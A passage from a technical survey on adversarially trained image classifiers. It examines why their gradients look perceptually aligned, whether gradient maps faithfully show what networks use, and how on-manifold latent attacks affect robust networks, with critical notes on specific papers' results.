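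To measure perceptual alignment, Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to compare each gradient with a diffusion model's score. They chose the diffusion model's noise level beforehand, based on how good its scores looked. For ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, they compared the gradient of the predicted class with that class's score. For CIFAR-10, they compared the sum of the gradients over all classes with the score of the whole dataset, and using single classes led to the same conclusion. They also tested ready-made robust networks on full-size ImageNet, where the resemblance rose with the perturbation size used in training.

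Resemblance to the score is a rather indirect test of the theory. The ideal classifier's gradient is a difference between scores, and on the signal manifold it would leave out the background. The score covers the entire image, so a gradient that closely resembles it may contain background too. The score estimate also comes from a denoiser, and a denoiser set for heavy noise will probably smooth a clean photograph, most of all at the edges. Robust networks' gradients also emphasise edges, so the output of an edge detector with no information about classes might resemble the score estimate too. Including an edge detector in the comparison would show how much of the resemblance depends on what the network has learned.

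The theory also doesn't explain why the resemblance peaks and then declines. In the two-input model, $\rho$ stays at zero however large the penalty becomes. A possible reason comes from a model with several on-manifold features, where a squared penalty multiplies the weight of a feature with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. Strong penalties therefore remove fine detail first and keep only the broadest patterns. The gradient could then remain tangent to the manifold while looking less and less like a score. Measuring $\rho$ in the excessive regime would test this.

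Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal manifold on a version of MNIST with a distractor. Each image contained a digit with the letter "A" placed randomly above or below it. They added noise to the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes a network concentrate on the informative part of an image. It is weaker evidence about tangent directions, because random noise on a digit doesn't produce another plausible digit either, so both kinds of noise are mostly off-manifold and differ mainly in location.

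Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, though they think their argument about the penalty could be made rigorous under simplifying assumptions. They also acknowledge that they can measure alignment with the Bayes-optimal classifier only through the diffusion model, because nobody has that classifier for real photographs. A separate question is whether a meaningful-looking gradient also shows what the network relies on.

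### Smoothness and the orientation of the boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos explain recognisable gradients without appealing to a manifold. They argue that the ordinary loss orients the decision boundary so that gradients point toward regions where data are common. The gradient penalty then smooths the network's output, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't get stuck in a poor solution far from the data. In their view, these two effects are enough to make adversarial perturbations recognisable.

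They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, training each for 15 epochs from the same initial weights. They ran targeted PGD from random noise for 2,048 steps, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and judged the resulting images by eye.

| Training | Smoothing | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none added | mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation | indirect | interesting patterns, mostly unidentifiable |
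| Gradient penalties | direct | recognisable parts, such as tyres or antlers |
| Adversarial training, one step or PGD | through attacks | often recognisable as the class |
| TRADES, normal weight | through attacks | less recognisable than the other attack-based methods |
| TRADES, very high weight | almost the only aim | unrecognisable |

Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened predictions. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty, with adjustable weight, for differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

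The TRADES results are the most informative. With the normal weight, TRADES produced the most robust network but not the most recognisable images, so robustness and recognisability don't always rise together. With a weight of 10,000, the network labelled every image a ship. This shows that smoothness alone isn't enough, but only in an extreme case, since a network with a constant output has almost no gradient to follow. The comparison would be stronger with intermediate weights and with judges who didn't know which network had produced each image.

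The smoothness account is similar to the manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues. Orienting the boundary corresponds to the on-manifold sensitivity needed to fit the labels, and smoothing penalises sensitivity in all directions. The manifold account is more specific. If gradients become recognisable because their off-manifold part shrinks, as it predicts, penalising only that part should work about as well as penalising the whole gradient.

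A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows that adversarial training can also change gradients when noise fills every direction, so that no direction is off-manifold. Each data point has one feature that matches the label about 95% of the time, and many noisy features that each depend on it very slightly. An ordinary linear classifier combines the weak features and is over 99% accurate, but a small $\ell_\infty$ attack cuts its accuracy to below 1%. The adversarially trained classifier relies on the strong feature and keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training thus shifts the gradient from the many weak features to the one reliable feature, and this shift might also make gradients on photographs easier to recognise.

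### Training gradients to lie in the tangent space

Peng and colleagues recently came close to testing the manifold account directly. They fine-tuned a face-recognition network with a reward for gradients that lie in the tangent space, without any adversarial training. They estimated the tangent space from the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which builds each 64 × 64 face from 256 numbers. In this setting, a random direction has an on-manifold share of about 0.14.

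| Network | Average on-manifold share | Approximate $\rho$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine-tuning | 0.175 | 0.97 | 96.5% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 0.94 | 94.9% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 0.89 | 93.8% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 0.84 | 91.8% |

As the on-manifold share rose, the gradients showed clearer facial structure, even though at least 84% of the squared gradient was still off-manifold. This supports the manifold account, because the training changed the direction of the gradients without optimizing for robustness. However, the decoder's tangent directions are changes to faces, so anything pushed toward them may look more like a face. Comparing the gradients with random noise that has the same on-manifold share would show how much the classifier contributes.

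The accuracy figures fit the theory less well. If off-manifold sensitivity is useless for fitting the labels, removing some of it should not lower accuracy, yet accuracy fell from the start. The estimated tangent space may leave out directions that help to tell people apart. The fine-tuning itself may also have reduced accuracy, since it used only about 2,700 images from 100 people. Fine-tuning for equally long without the reward would help distinguish between these explanations.

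Peng and colleagues also measured networks at different stages of ordinary training and found that the on-manifold share stayed roughly constant as accuracy changed. Ordinary networks therefore don't seem to approach the ideal classifier's tangent gradients merely by becoming more accurate.

Peng and colleagues averaged an ordinary face classifier's gradients over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, and separately over slightly cropped, flipped and rotated copies. Without any retraining, both averages aligned better with an image generator's tangent space than single gradients did. This suggests that SmoothGrad works because the off-manifold parts of the gradient vary from copy to copy and partly cancel, while the on-manifold parts are more consistent and remain.

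### Classifiers as energy-based models

Another explanation treats the classifier as a hidden model of the images themselves. Let $Z_y(x)$ be the network's score for class $y$ before the softmax, the step that converts class scores into probabilities. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reads these numbers as a joint probability of images and labels:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{Z_y(x)}}{C},$$

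where $C$ is a constant. The energy of an image with label $y$ is $-Z_y(x)$, so low energy means high probability. Under this reading, the gradient of $Z_y$ is the score of class $y$. If the hidden model is good, the gradients should therefore resemble a diffusion model's scores.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score changes all the gradients by $\nabla g$ but leaves every predicted probability the same. The labels therefore don't determine these gradients, and something else must give them their structure. To test whether the hidden image model does this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to match the scores of the data as well as the labels. Its gradients became more structured, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Training that made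 the hidden model worse made the gradients less structured. They conjectured that score matching may have similar effects to adversarial training, but didn't test this.

The same freedom affects the comparison with diffusion scores, because Srinivas and colleagues took their gradients before the softmax. Adversarial training doesn't remove this freedom, because adding $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the loss unchanged at every point, including the attacked ones. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, argues that robust gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the training attack depends on them. That is reasonable for gradients of the loss, but not for gradients of individual class scores.

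*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses energy to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. The cross-entropy loss is the energy of the image with its label minus the energy of the image alone. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the energy of the labelled image, and each training update then lowered it. Over time this should leave a flat region of low energy around real images, so that following the gradient downhill leads toward them. The energy of the image alone showed no consistent trend, and leaving it out of generation gave better pictures.

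Random noise can also raise an image's energy, but less efficiently than an attack, so Zhu and colleagues predicted that noise would have to be stronger to have the same effect. They trained otherwise ordinary classifiers with noise levels of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255. Only the network trained with the strongest noise produced clearly recognisable cars, birds and ships, although all three had nearly the same accuracy on clean images. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) explains the effect mathematically by showing that training on Gaussian noise includes an implicit objective that aligns gradients.

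The energy account and the off-manifold account differ on what happens away from natural images. A good image model should give unnatural images high energy, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) includes adversarial examples among the inputs whose energy such a model should raise. Adversarial training lowers the energy of these examples instead. Near a thin manifold, a good image model's energy rises steeply away from the manifold, whereas an off-manifold-robust classifier is nearly flat in that direction.

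One could test this by moving photographs a short way off the manifold and measuring the gradient there. If the gradient points back toward the manifold, the classifier has learned something about which images are natural. If the gradient still points along the manifold, the classifier has only learned to ignore small moves off it.

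## Whether these gradients show what the model uses

A gradient can look meaningful to people without showing which pixels a network relies on, because people judge it by comparing it with the photograph. To find out what the network relies on, one has to change the pixels or the network and see what happens.

Even an exact gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network's cat score rises as the whiskers in a photograph become clearer, but levels off once they are clear enough. In a photograph with clear whiskers, the gradient at the whisker pixels is then zero, although erasing the whiskers might change the label.

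### Sharp pictures unrelated to the decision

Guided backpropagation, a popular way of making gradients look cleaner, shows that visual quality can be misleading. Computing a gradient means working backwards through the layers from a class score to the pixels. At each ReLU unit, the ordinary gradient passes through only if the unit was active for that image. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative gradient value to zero at these units, and its pictures have crisp outlines where ordinary gradients look noisy.

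Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple convolutional network with many random, untrained filters, whichever class score it starts from. The filters that are active for a patch of the image tend to resemble it. Guided backpropagation adds them up with positive weights only, so their random differences cancel and the resemblance remains. An ordinary gradient adds them up with both positive and negative weights, so the resemblance cancels too, leaving noise.

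In a trained VGG-16, the filters removed some parts of the image, such as patches without edges, but the guided-backpropagation picture was still almost the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues attacked a panda photograph so that the network labelled it "busby", the guided-backpropagation picture hardly changed, but the ordinary gradient changed considerably.

The result doesn't apply to the plain gradients of adversarially trained networks, because plain gradients do depend on the class. But it does mean that sharp outlines in a picture aren't evidence that the picture explains a decision.

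### Removing pixels and retraining

Kim, Seo and Jeon cite this problem in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, where they followed their distance measurements with a test of whether gradients identify important pixels. They used two procedures developed by Hooker and colleagues, remove and retrain (ROAR) and keep and retrain (KAR):

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 with a particular training attack.
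2. Use its loss gradient to rank the pixels of every image by importance.
3. Replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with a constant value. ROAR replaces the pixels ranked most important, and KAR those ranked least important.
4. Train three new networks on the altered images and average their test accuracies.

A good ranking should reduce accuracy a lot under ROAR and very little under KAR. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy after replacing a fraction $p$ of the pixels, the scores are

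$$\mu_{\text{ROAR}} = \int \big(A_{\text{random}}(p) - A_{\text{gradient}}(p)\big)\,dp, \qquad \mu_{\text{KAR}} = \int \big(A_{\text{gradient}}(p) - A_{\text{random}}(p)\big)\,dp.$$

A positive score means that the gradient's ranking is better than a random one.

Both scores rose strongly with the training budget for both norms and both attack objectives, except for the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks under KAR. Kim, Seo and Jeon also tested Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient value by the pixel value, and it scored better than the plain gradient. This is expected in a test that removes pixels. If a network's output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, the value Gradient × Input assigns to that pixel.

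They had set out to check whether even the worst adversarially trained network scores higher than the best ordinary one. A correlation with the budget doesn't establish this, because networks trained with very small budgets might score no better than ordinary ones.

The printed $\ell_\infty$ budgets probably contain an error. The $\ell_2$ budgets run from 0 to 1.6 in 20 steps of 0.08, but the $\ell_\infty$ budgets are listed as running from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, which makes 200 steps. An upper limit of 0.04 would give 20 steps and fit the budgets of 0.005 to 0.02 in the distance experiment. A step size of 0.02 would also give 20 steps, but the largest budget would then be 51/255 on the usual pixel scale, more than six times the common 8/255. A network this small would probably learn very little under such an attack.

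### Norms and the trade-off with accuracy

Scores fell almost steadily as accuracy on clean images rose, with the same exception as before. This trade-off was slightly better for $\ell_2$-trained networks under ROAR, and much better for $\ell_\infty$-trained networks under KAR. Kim, Seo and Jeon conclude that $\ell_2$ training is better at emphasising important pixels and $\ell_\infty$ training at identifying unimportant ones. This roughly matches how the gradients look, since a sparse gradient marks large areas as unimportant.

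The smoothness of $\ell_2$-trained models' gradients may also explain why their KAR scores didn't follow the trend. A smooth gradient that switches from positive to negative must pass through values near zero, possibly in the middle of the object. If KAR ranks pixels by the gradient's absolute value, it removes those pixels as unimportant. If it ranks them by signed value, it removes the pixels with the most negative gradients, even though the loss depends strongly on them. The paper doesn't specify which ranking it used.

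Designers can also partly control how a gradient map looks through training. In *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong (2024) proposes norm-based training methods that influence these maps. A sparse map is therefore not necessarily more accurate, although a network trained this way may actually depend on fewer pixels.

Larger training budgets lower accuracy and raise the scores, so the trade-off between accuracy and scores is not a separate finding. Telling whether less accurate networks generally have more informative gradients would require a control such as Zhang and Zhu's underfitted network.

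To reduce the trade-off, Kim, Seo and Jeon suggest looking for better ways to train with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because of their large advantage under KAR. They also suggest combining adversarial training with more elaborate explanation methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the photograph.

### What retraining can show

Without retraining, a loss of accuracy would be hard to interpret. An image with half its pixels missing is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network might fail even if the missing pixels were irrelevant. Retraining lets a network adapt to the missing pixels, but the retrained network isn't the one that produced the ranking. The test therefore measures how much information about the label a network of that kind can still extract from the altered images.

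A network retrained without the highlighted pixels can use different information from the original network. Suppose every image contains the same information about the label on the left and on the right, and the original network uses only the left side. A perfectly accurate map would highlight the left side. But removing that side would not reduce the retrained network's accuracy, because it would learn to use the right side instead.

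The shape of the gaps can also reveal the label. If a map follows the outline of a ship, replacing those pixels with a constant value leaves a ship-shaped mark that the new network can learn to recognise. This would lower the map's score under ROAR. Under KAR, the pattern of remaining pixels can reveal the outline in the same way, which would raise the score and could explain part of the $\ell_\infty$ advantage there.

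A more serious problem is that a pixel ranking can score well under ROAR without any information about the network. On MNIST, Bordt and colleagues ranked each pixel by how closely a change to that pixel alone lines up with the tangent space, ignoring the classifier. This ranking did better under ROAR than every explanation method they tested. Adversarial training turns gradients toward the tangent space, so it could raise their ROAR scores simply by making them describe the images better.

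On MNIST, the informative pixels are mostly those that vary from digit to digit. Bordt and colleagues point out that the tangent-space ranking would do badly if the images also contained varied but irrelevant objects. Photographs often contain such objects, so the problem may be smaller on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Zhu avoided retraining by altering only the test images. Besides the stylised images, they used a filter that pushes every pixel value toward black or white, which removes texture but keeps most outlines. Adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive to this loss of texture than ordinary ones, and their sensitivity maps still highlighted the outlines in the altered images. The maps and the accuracy figures are both evidence that these networks rely more on shape, but this is far from showing that the maps are right pixel by pixel.

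### Images with a known irrelevant part

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the top of a ranking directly with the bottom. They ranked pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score. They then retrained one set of networks on images containing only the top $k$% of pixels and another on images containing only the bottom $k$%:

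$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

A random ranking has an expected DiffROAR of zero. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative when $k$ was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients contained more usable information about the label than those with the largest. Smaller networks did no better than random on Fashion-MNIST but had positive values on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

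Adversarial training with either norm much improved the DiffROAR values. On SVHN, they rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points at $k = 10$. Larger training budgets increased DiffROAR at every $k$ on all four datasets. Versions of the test without retraining gave broadly similar results, though less consistently across architectures.

Shah and colleagues then built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other always contains the same square pattern. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks labelled 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks based their decisions on the digit.

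The ordinary networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images.

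They proved that this can happen in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, the informative block can appear in any of several positions. One classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally strong at all of those positions and zero where the block never appears.

A small version shows why adversarial training helps. Each input has ten coordinates, one of the first five is the label (+1 or −1), and the rest are zero. The sum

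$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

always has the right sign, but its gradient is 1 at all five coordinates, wherever the label is. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75, which is enough to reverse its sign. A network can resist this attack by ignoring values between −0.5 and 0.5, because the attack leaves the true signal at 0.65 or more in size and every other coordinate at 0.35 or less. The gradient is then zero everywhere except at the signal. Shah and colleagues observed this contrast when they trained networks on these data.

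The BlockMNIST result is stronger evidence of faithfulness than any retraining score, because it compares the gradient with the behaviour of the same network. The small version of the dataset consists of ten isolated points, which have no tangent directions, so adversarial training can make gradients more specific to each prediction without aligning them with a manifold. This matters for Kim, Seo and Jeon's suggestion that gradients may reflect a network's decisions better when they are closer to the manifold.

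### A steady rise or a peak

Kim, Seo and Jeon's scores kept rising with the training budget, but Srinivas and colleagues found that the resemblance between gradients and diffusion scores peaks and then declines in the last of their three regimes of robustness. The difference could come from the measure, the range of budgets or the size of the networks.

ROAR and KAR depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so a gradient that keeps just the broad shape of an object can still do well. LPIPS compares visual patterns, so losing fine detail could lower the resemblance while leaving the ranking largely intact. Resemblance to a diffusion score also doesn't test what the network uses, because that score doesn't depend on the network.

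The range of budgets may matter just as much. The largest $\ell_2$ budget of Kim, Seo and Jeon is 0.8 on the usual pixel scale, while Srinivas and colleagues deliberately increased theirs until accuracy fell steeply. The smaller range might cover only the rising part of the curve. The probable misprint matters here too, because a steady rise up to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 would be much harder to reconcile with a peak. The rise can't continue forever in any case, because a large enough budget forces a network to give almost the same output for every image, and its gradient then contains hardly any information for ranking pixels.

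Network size is a less likely explanation. Kim, Seo and Jeon used a small network, but Shah and colleagues also found a rise with the training budget in a ResNet-50. A small network should also run out of capacity sooner, so its gradients should deteriorate at smaller budgets, not larger ones. Applying both measures to the same networks, with budgets large enough to ruin their accuracy, would help settle the question.

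### Readable gradients and accurate ones

Bordt and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people prefer explanations that lie closer to the tangent space. Participants chose between two pictures without being told anything about explanations or manifolds. In the first comparison in the table, they judged which picture better highlighted the object, and in the other two, which was more structured.

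| Picture A | Picture B | Chose A | Chose B | On-manifold share of A | On-manifold share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 gradient | Gradient × Input | 36 | 217 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Off-manifold part, MNIST | On-manifold part | 0 | 580 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST explanation with the lower share | The one with the higher share | 143 | 315 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

These are clear results about how explanations look, but they don't show that the preferred pictures describe the network more accurately. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, for example, multiplying the gradient by the image puts some of the photograph into the explanation, which helps people recognise the object. Shah and colleagues summarise earlier tests in which Gradient × Input maps stayed much the same after the network's weights were randomised, while plain gradients did not.

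Bordt and colleagues propose that an explanation must lie in the tangent space of the image manifold, so a pattern perpendicular to that space doesn't count as one even if the network responds to it strongly. They accept that this condition isn't sufficient, because a random tangent vector looks structured but has nothing to do with the classifier.

That condition makes sense if an explanation has to be understandable, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out what a network does. An ordinary network can respond strongly to patterns that look like static, and an accurate picture of its sensitivity would then look like static too. This can happen even when the network makes few errors. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie in the tangent space for almost half of the data and are perpendicular to it for almost all of the rest.

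Their measurements during training support the same conclusion. On MNIST, the gradient's on-manifold share started at chance, rose quickly, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline, so it seems to change the network itself in a way that makes an accurate picture of its sensitivity easier to interpret.

### Counterfactual explanations

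A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different label. Finding one means minimising

$$r(x, x') + \lambda L(f(x'), y'),$$

where $r$ is a measure of distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and $y'$ is the desired label. A targeted adversarial attack solves the same problem, so the choice of $r$ largely determines whether the result is a meaningful change or faint noise.

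In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (January 2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues measure distance with the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their method finds a path of images between the original and a real example of the target class, all produced by an image generator $g$ from codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$. It makes the path as smooth as possible by minimising

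$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2, \qquad \delta t = 1/T,$$

where $h_k$ gives the activations in the network's $k$-th chosen layer and $w_k$ corrects for the layer's size. The method then frees the far end of the path and pulls it toward the original image while keeping the target label.

On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, the method changed the label 95% of the time, about as often as four earlier methods. Its images were more natural, with an FID of 8.3 compared with 12.7 for the next best. One earlier method made smaller pixel changes, but Zaher and colleagues judged the results they pictured from it to be adversarial examples. Several of the other measures use robust features, as the method itself does, so they may favour it, although the evaluation used a different network from the one that defined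 the path.

The method explains ordinary classifiers and uses the robust network only to decide which changes count as small. Each search starts with a real picture of the target class. If a path turns a cat into a convincing dog, almost any accurate classifier should change its label, whichever features it uses. The result shows that the classifier responds to a natural change, but not that it depends on the features that changed. Running the method on classifiers with different known weaknesses would show how much the explanations depend on the classifier.

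When a robust classifier's own gradients guide the change to an image, no image generator makes the result look natural, so the result can reveal a poor feature. For example, Santurkar and colleagues' network seemed to associate blue sky with horses. A method that guaranteed a convincing horse might have hidden that association.

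## Attacks along the manifold after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to small off-manifold changes, but an attacker who moves an image along an estimated manifold can still cause many errors. It is hard to tell how many of these are real errors, because such a change can also turn the image into a genuine example of another class. Stutz and colleagues argued that on-manifold errors are essentially ordinary test errors. If so, there is little reason to expect training on off-manifold perturbations to remove them.

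### Attacks on the latent code

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of networks' vulnerability is due to on-manifold examples. Their first attack, like that of Stutz and colleagues, encodes an image with an autoencoder, changes the latent code instead of the pixels, and decodes the result. The encoder and decoder also receive the true label, which is meant to keep the image in its class.

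For CIFAR-10, each code has 128 numbers and the latent budget $\eta$ is 0.1. The PGD attack has the usual pixel budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy after four kinds of training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | PGD attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | on PGD attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | on latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
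| MNIST | on both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | on PGD attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | on latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | on both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD by 45 percentage points but its accuracy under the latent attack by only 5. Training on latent attacks improved robustness to them but left the network vulnerable to PGD. Joint training kept nearly all of both benefits. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the PGD-trained network had 27.27% accuracy under PGD and 4.18% under the latent attack.

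Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. The table can't establish this, because a latent budget of 0.1 and a pixel budget of 8/255 have no common scale. Any latent attack would look weak with a small enough budget, and on MNIST the latent attack was already weaker than the pixel attack against the ordinary network. The better-supported finding is that robustness to one kind of attack provides little robustness to the other.

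Even the low scores under the latent attack are hard to interpret on CIFAR-10. The attack starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original photograph, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder produced blurred images on this dataset. A network, and sometimes a person, might misclassify a blurred reconstruction even before the attack. Measuring accuracy on the reconstructions before the attack would show how much of the drop the attack causes.

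The decoder's access to the label may make latent attacks on MNIST too easy to classify. The network trained on latent attacks labelled 99.66% of digits correctly under a one-step latent attack, compared with 98.63% of clean digits. The decoder probably produces unusually typical digits, or leaves marks specific to each class that the network learns to recognise. Training on latent attacks may therefore protect less well against real changes in handwriting than the table suggests.

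### Attacks on principal components

A small change to a code can alter the image a lot, so Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack with an ordinary $\ell_2$ limit on the pixel change. They computed the principal components of each class's training images and restricted the perturbation to either the top components, which stand in for the manifold, or the bottom ones.

An unrestricted attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 to 5.27%. Attacks within the top 500 components reduced it to 12%, and attacks within the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. Comparing these two restricted attacks is fairer because they have the same length and number of dimensions. The result fits poorly with the boundary-tilting account, which suggests that low-variance directions should be the most damaging.

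But 500 is far higher than the neighbour-based estimates of CIFAR-10's dimension, which ran from 13 to 34, so most directions in the "on-manifold" attack may lead off the manifold. The top components of photographs are also mostly smooth patterns, so the result could simply mean that the network is more sensitive to smooth patterns than to fine-grained noise.

Xiao and colleagues report that the adversarially trained network has 58.74% accuracy under attacks on the bottom 1,000 components and 66.43% under attacks on the top 1,000, yet they conclude that it resists off-manifold attacks better. These two numbers are probably swapped. The clean accuracies, given as 92.14% for the ordinary network and 95.71% for the adversarially trained one, are probably swapped too, since the ordinary network is more accurate on CIFAR-100 (80.34% against 67.18%).

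Swapping the numbers would not resolve every inconsistency. The adversarially trained network reportedly keeps 73.22% accuracy under unrestricted PGD, yet attacks confined to some of the components reportedly lower it further. A restricted attack can't do more damage than the best unrestricted attack of the same size, so either the restricted attacks had a larger budget or the unrestricted one was far from the best possible. The experiment needs repeating before it can count as evidence about adversarially trained networks.

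### Why adversarial training concentrates on low-variance directions

Xiao and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which the manifold is known. The two classes have bell-shaped distributions with opposite centres, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance. Training estimates the centre and covariance by maximum likelihood, and the classifier uses the resulting linear rule.

The loss for a point depends on its squared distance from its class's centre in each direction, divided by the variance in that direction. A step of a given length therefore raises the loss most in the directions where the data vary least, so an attack with a Euclidean budget concentrates on those directions. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, any step along it makes the loss infinite.

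Adversarial training responds by overestimating the variance. In a modified problem where the budget holds on average over the data, a direction with true variance $v$ ends up with an estimated variance larger by the factor

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{cv} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{cv}},$$

where $c$ is a constant that gets smaller as the budget grows. The classifier's weight on each direction is the centre's coordinate divided by the estimated variance, so the weight shrinks by the same factor. With $c = 100$, the effect is as follows.

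| True variance | Overestimated by a factor of | Remaining share of the original weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 0.0001 | 111 | 0.9% |

Adversarial training thus almost removes the classifier's reliance on low-variance directions but barely changes its reliance on high-variance ones. Kim, Seo and Jeon similarly conjectured that adversarial training removes boundary tilt.

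Training on latent attacks works differently because the decoder scales each step by how much the data vary in that direction. If the data lie in a flat $q$-dimensional subspace, this training inflates the variance by the same factor in every direction within the subspace. It does nothing outside the subspace, so an attacker can still use those directions.

Latent attacks can do substantial damage in this model. If the latent step has a root-mean-square length of $\eta$, the exact formula in the paper implies that the average loss rises by

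$$\sqrt{q}\,\eta + \frac{\eta^2}{2}.$$

The paper's summary gives the rise in loss as proportional to $\eta^2$, which understates it for small attacks. The loss here measures how improbable a point is for its own class, so an attack can raise it by pushing the point directly away from the other class, even though this would make the classifier more confident in the correct class. The theorems therefore explain which directions are focused on in adversarial training, but they don't predict how often on-manifold attacks cause errors.

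Xiao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by generating adversarial examples for trained networks and measuring their variance. Examples made for PGD-trained networks had more variance than clean images in the bottom components, and examples made for latent-trained networks had more in the top ones. The first result only weakly supports the pattern, because adding random noise to every image would also increase the variance in the bottom components by a large proportion.

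### Training on both kinds of attack

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) had already proposed joint training in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, minimising the sum of the loss under a pixel attack and the loss under a latent attack. To avoid errors from poor reconstructions, they trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and replaced every photograph with the closest image the generator could produce. Both attacks therefore start from images exactly on the generator's manifold, and they measured clean accuracy on such images too.

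| Training of a ResNet-50 | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | Latent attack | Fog | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 1.70% |
| On PGD attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 41.98% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 5.92% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.36% |

These results are better evidence of a remaining vulnerability than the CIFAR-10 ones, because the PGD-trained network labelled 73% of the same generated images correctly before the attack. Xiao and colleagues reprint them under the heading "ImageNet", but the 0.03% they mistakenly give for the latent-trained network under PGD is for a different network, trained on one-step latent attacks.

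Joint training improved accuracy under fog and $\ell_2$ attacks by about ten points compared with PGD training alone, although it used neither attack in training. Most of the gains remained on the original photographs, where accuracy rose from 23.28% to 36.25% under the fog attack but fell from 37.32% to 34.63% under PGD. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training, since the joint method uses two altered copies of each image. A network trained on two different PGD copies of each image would be a useful control.

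Latent training also raised clean accuracy here, but lowered it by 13 points on CIFAR-10. The quality of the generator is a likely reason, as it was for Stutz and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST.

Lin and colleagues didn't ask people to label the attacked images. If the attack changed the true class of some images, even a perfect classifier would score below 100% under the latent attack, and training on those images would teach the network wrong labels.

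### Keeping training examples near a class in feature space

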